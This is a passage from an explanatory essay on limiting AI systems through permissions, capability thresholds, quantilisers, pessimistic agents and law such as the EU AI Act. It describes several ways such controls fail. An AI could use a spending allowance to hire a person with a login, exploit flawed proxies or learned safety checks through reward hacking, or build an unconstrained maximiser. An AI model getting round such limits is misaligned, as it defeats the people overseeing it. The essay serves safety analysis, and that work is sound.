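Each limit has to protect against both a stupid process that already has great power and an intelligent program that starts with little power and gains more.

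| What people limit | Stupid process with great power | Intelligent program with little power |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Works if the limit acts fast enough | Works until the program finds a way round |
| Intelligence | Does nothing | Works if the limit is low enough |
| Optimisation | Helps with a wrong target, but not with a malfunction | Makes unusual routes to power rarer |

### Permissions, money and machinery

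A limit on power restricts what a process can use, such as accounts, funds, machines and network connections. It works well on unintelligent processes because they don't search for ways around it. The automatic stop that Knight lacked, for example, would have worked even if nobody at the firm had known that Power Peg existed.

An intelligent program may use the power it has to get more, so an engineer has to check both how much a limit allows and what the program could obtain by using that allowance. A program allowed to spend $100 a day can pay someone for an hour's work, and that person may have a login that the program lacks. Limits on individual copies can also add up to a loose limit on the group. If each of the 1,200 agents that shared messages before the Hugging Face attack had been allowed to spend $100 a day, together they could have spent $120,000 a day.

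Limits on power also help when a person, rather than the AI system, has the harmful goal. If laboratories refuse to make dangerous DNA, Nielsen's cultist has a harder time producing a virus, whatever an AI system has told him. But these limits make a system less useful, so its owners will be tempted to relax them as it builds a good record.

### Keeping the system weak or narrow

The wing program is safe partly because it is so narrow. Byrnes's self-unaware oracle applies the same idea more selectively, since it would lack only the knowledge that it exists. Governments and companies can also require extra safeguards for any model that shows dangerous abilities in tests or whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power.

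These measures address the second danger, because a program that can't find security holes won't gain power by exploiting them. They do nothing about the first danger. For example, no sensible capability threshold would have covered the Slammer worm.

Limiting a system's intelligence can make things worse if people give it the power anyway. If a city automates its floodgates, it should want a controller that can tell a flood from a broken sensor. A simpler controller would be less likely to seek power but more likely to cause deaths by confusing the two.

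Thresholds also need to cover every developer who might reach them. If one company holds back a dangerous ability, others may release it within months, as AISI's comparison with an open-weight model suggests.

### Taylor's quantiliser

The best-known way to limit optimisation comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her quantiliser, published in 2016, works as follows:

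1. Start with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action. It might be the chance that a trusted person would take that action.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy scores.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the quantiliser imitates the base. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximiser, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

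Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. (An action on the boundary may get less.) So for every action:

probability under the quantiliser ≤ base probability ÷ q

Now attach any cost to each action, as long as no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by the costs and adding them up gives:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ expected cost of the base ÷ q

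Nobody has to know what the costs are, which makes this useful against a wrong target. The designers may never have imagined a particular disaster, but if the base distribution rarely causes it, the quantiliser can't cause it very often either. Suppose the base causes a disaster once in a million choices, whatever happened before:

| q | Increase in risk, at most | Chance of disaster per choice, at most | Over 1,000 choices, at most about |
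|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy. Since a single action might account for all the harm, the only safe rule is to cap the increase in every action's probability at a factor of 1/q. Under that cap, the method gets the highest proxy score by giving the top-scoring actions the full increase.

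The last column assumes that each disaster comes from a single choice, but some disasters need a series of choices that each look ordinary. Suppose a disaster takes ten particular actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under the base. The base would cause it once in a hundred billion billion attempts. But if each action is the top-scoring 1% at its step, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks it every time, and the disaster is certain. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

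The designers could have the quantiliser choose a whole ten-step plan at once. The disaster would then be at most 100 times as likely as under the base, which is still negligible. However, the quantiliser would apply only one selection's worth of optimisation to all ten steps.

### What 6.6 bits can buy

In the bit measure, a quantiliser adds:

optimisation = log₂(1/q)

Choosing from the top 1% of options amounts to about 6.6 bits of optimisation, roughly the same as picking the best of 100. That is plenty to find a better route to the airport, but it may be far too little for a hard problem.

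If the base distribution sets the switches of the 20-switch lock at random, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 opens the lock at most 100 times in 1,048,576 attempts, or about once in 10,500. To be sure of opening it, the quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million. At that setting, a disaster that the base causes once in a million choices could also become certain.

With a better base, one that describes what locksmiths do, opening the lock is an ordinary result and takes hardly any extra optimisation. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and would like done somewhat better. For a task at which people succeed once in a billion tries, the designers would need about 30 bits of optimisation, and the guarantee would allow harm up to a billion times that of the base.

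The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The simplest way to quantilise is to sample actions from the base and choose among the best, which takes at least 100 samples per choice for the top 1% and a million for 20 bits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a lot of computation for the advantage it brings, so quantilisers might not compete well with other systems even if they are safer.

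### When the guarantee fails

How much safety the bound provides depends on the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli proved that quantilisers whose base treats every outcome as equally likely also tend to seek power. In the Pac-Man example, choosing from the top part of the list still favours survival under most settings of his utilities.

The guarantee also requires that costs are never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when they can be, because the proxy misses benefits as well as harms. If 1% of a doctor's prescriptions have a hidden benefit worth 1,000 and another 1% do hidden harm worth 1,000, these cancel out on average and the doctor looks harmless. But a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might choose only the harmful prescriptions. If hidden benefits and harms have no limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.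 If harms are limited but benefits aren't, either imitating or maximising offers a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple simulations, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from the higher-scoring human demonstrations, which numbered between 380 and 3,835 per task.

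Quantilisers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which overstates the results. These experiments support limiting optimisation, but they give little reason to prefer a quantiliser to a good imitator.

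A quantiliser might also build a maximiser to do its work. According to MIRI, it will avoid this if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points are correct. If one in a million choices in the base distribution is to build a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes that choice at most once in 10,000, but the cap doesn't apply to the maximiser once it exists. And if the base distribution describes AI engineers, building an optimiser is common, so the cap gives little protection.

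### Softer selection and pessimism

Developers already use something close to a quantiliser when they take the best of n answers from a language model. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, because the chosen answer's percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantiliser with q = 0.01, though its average choice is at about the 99th percentile instead of the 99.5th. The cap is relative to the model's ordinary answers, so it is useful only if those answers are rarely dangerous.

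A penalty on KL divergence does not cap how much more likely training can make a particular answer, because it limits only an average. Training could make an answer a trillion trillion times as likely, raising its probability from 10⁻³⁰ to one in a million, and add less than 0.0001 to the divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make that answer at most 100 times as likely.

Recent work mostly tries to make systems favour the highest-scoring option less strongly. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models that control robots generated 75 candidate actions and picked one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. The better settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 8 or 9 percentage points, from 43.8%. Most of that gain was lost when scores had very little influence on the choice, and no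 setting was best on every measure.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds random noise to the scores before choosing. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, the average error of the chosen option then approaches a fixed limit as the number of options grows:

limit = variance of the errors ÷ scale of the noise

With a variance of 1 and noise of scale 2, the average error has a limit of 0.5, whereas without noise it grows indefinitely. But noise of that size would make almost no difference in the heavy-tailed example, where the largest errors are far bigger. The quantiliser's cap holds for any distribution of errors.

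Another approach is to make the system pessimistic about anything unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a method previously used to reward curiosity so that it penalises unfamiliarity instead. It proves that this improves on best-of-n in a simplified model, which it doesn't present as a realistic picture of language models.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to agents that act over time. Real rewards in its model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward could be as low as −L, a very large loss. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent gives a scheme a 99% chance of a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of a reward of −1,000. The scheme's expected value is about −9, so the agent would rather continue as before. When the value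 it expects falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, over time, the agent's average performance catches up with its best mentor's, and that it needs the mentors' help with exploration less and less often. They also proved that if a sufficiently short computer program can recognise a kind of event, the agent's own policy never causes that kind of event before a mentor has. This is a stronger guarantee than one that disasters will be rare, but it doesn't rule out disasters that take a long program to recognise, and it requires the mentors to be safe.

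An agent could also aim for a set amount instead of as much as possible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that try to bring several totals within chosen ranges, such as making 90 to 110 paperclips for $5 to $10. Unlike a quantiliser, such an agent has no reason to prefer higher totals once they are within those ranges.

A safety check added to the proxy can be unreliable even if it rarely makes mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies outputs that pass a learned check but break the real constraint. Suppose a check accepts 990 safe plans and one unsafe plan. If breaking the constraint makes the task easier, the unsafe plan may score highest, and a maximiser would then choose it every time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers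 need to improve the proxy as well as limit the optimisation, since weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable score.

It also isn't clear how to train a large model to be a quantiliser throughout, rather than sampling from it and choosing among the samples. One of the people proposing risk-averse AI systems called this an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

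### Limits in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits both power and intelligence. It classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as managing electricity supplies or choosing job applicants. People must be able to oversee and stop these systems. These rules address the power a system is given, because the same software may be high-risk in a power station and unregulated in a game. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for most of these uses to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as lifts to August 2028.

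The EU's AI Act uses training computation as one test of whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose such a risk have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold doesn't forbid anyone to train a larger model, so it is more a trigger for safeguards than a cap on intelligence.

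Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and Goodhart's law applies to it as well. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, then after five years a developer could match today's threshold model with 1/32 of the compute and stay well below the threshold. The threshold also ignores the compute used to run a model, and using more of it improved results in AISI's cyber tests. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In doing so, it may consider which tools a model can use and how many businesses have access to it, so power matters even in the part of the Act about capability.

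The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act wouldn't cover something like Power Peg, the kind of case where premise 1 is strongest. The American rule that Knight broke does cover such software, because it applies to brokers however simple their software is.

The Act also doesn't apply to military systems, for which governments have relied on political commitments. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never stated this together before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He also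 said that neither had seemed about to hand such decisions to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

This is the simplest kind of limit on the power people give a machine, and it applies however intelligent the machine is. But the statement isn't a treaty. It includes no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later, so its effect depends on whether later governments honour it.

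It also covers only the decision. American policy under Biden went further by keeping a person involved in "informing" nuclear decisions as well as carrying them out (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). This matters because a president who has ten minutes and only one machine's assessment may have little real choice, whereas Petrov had ground radar as a second source.
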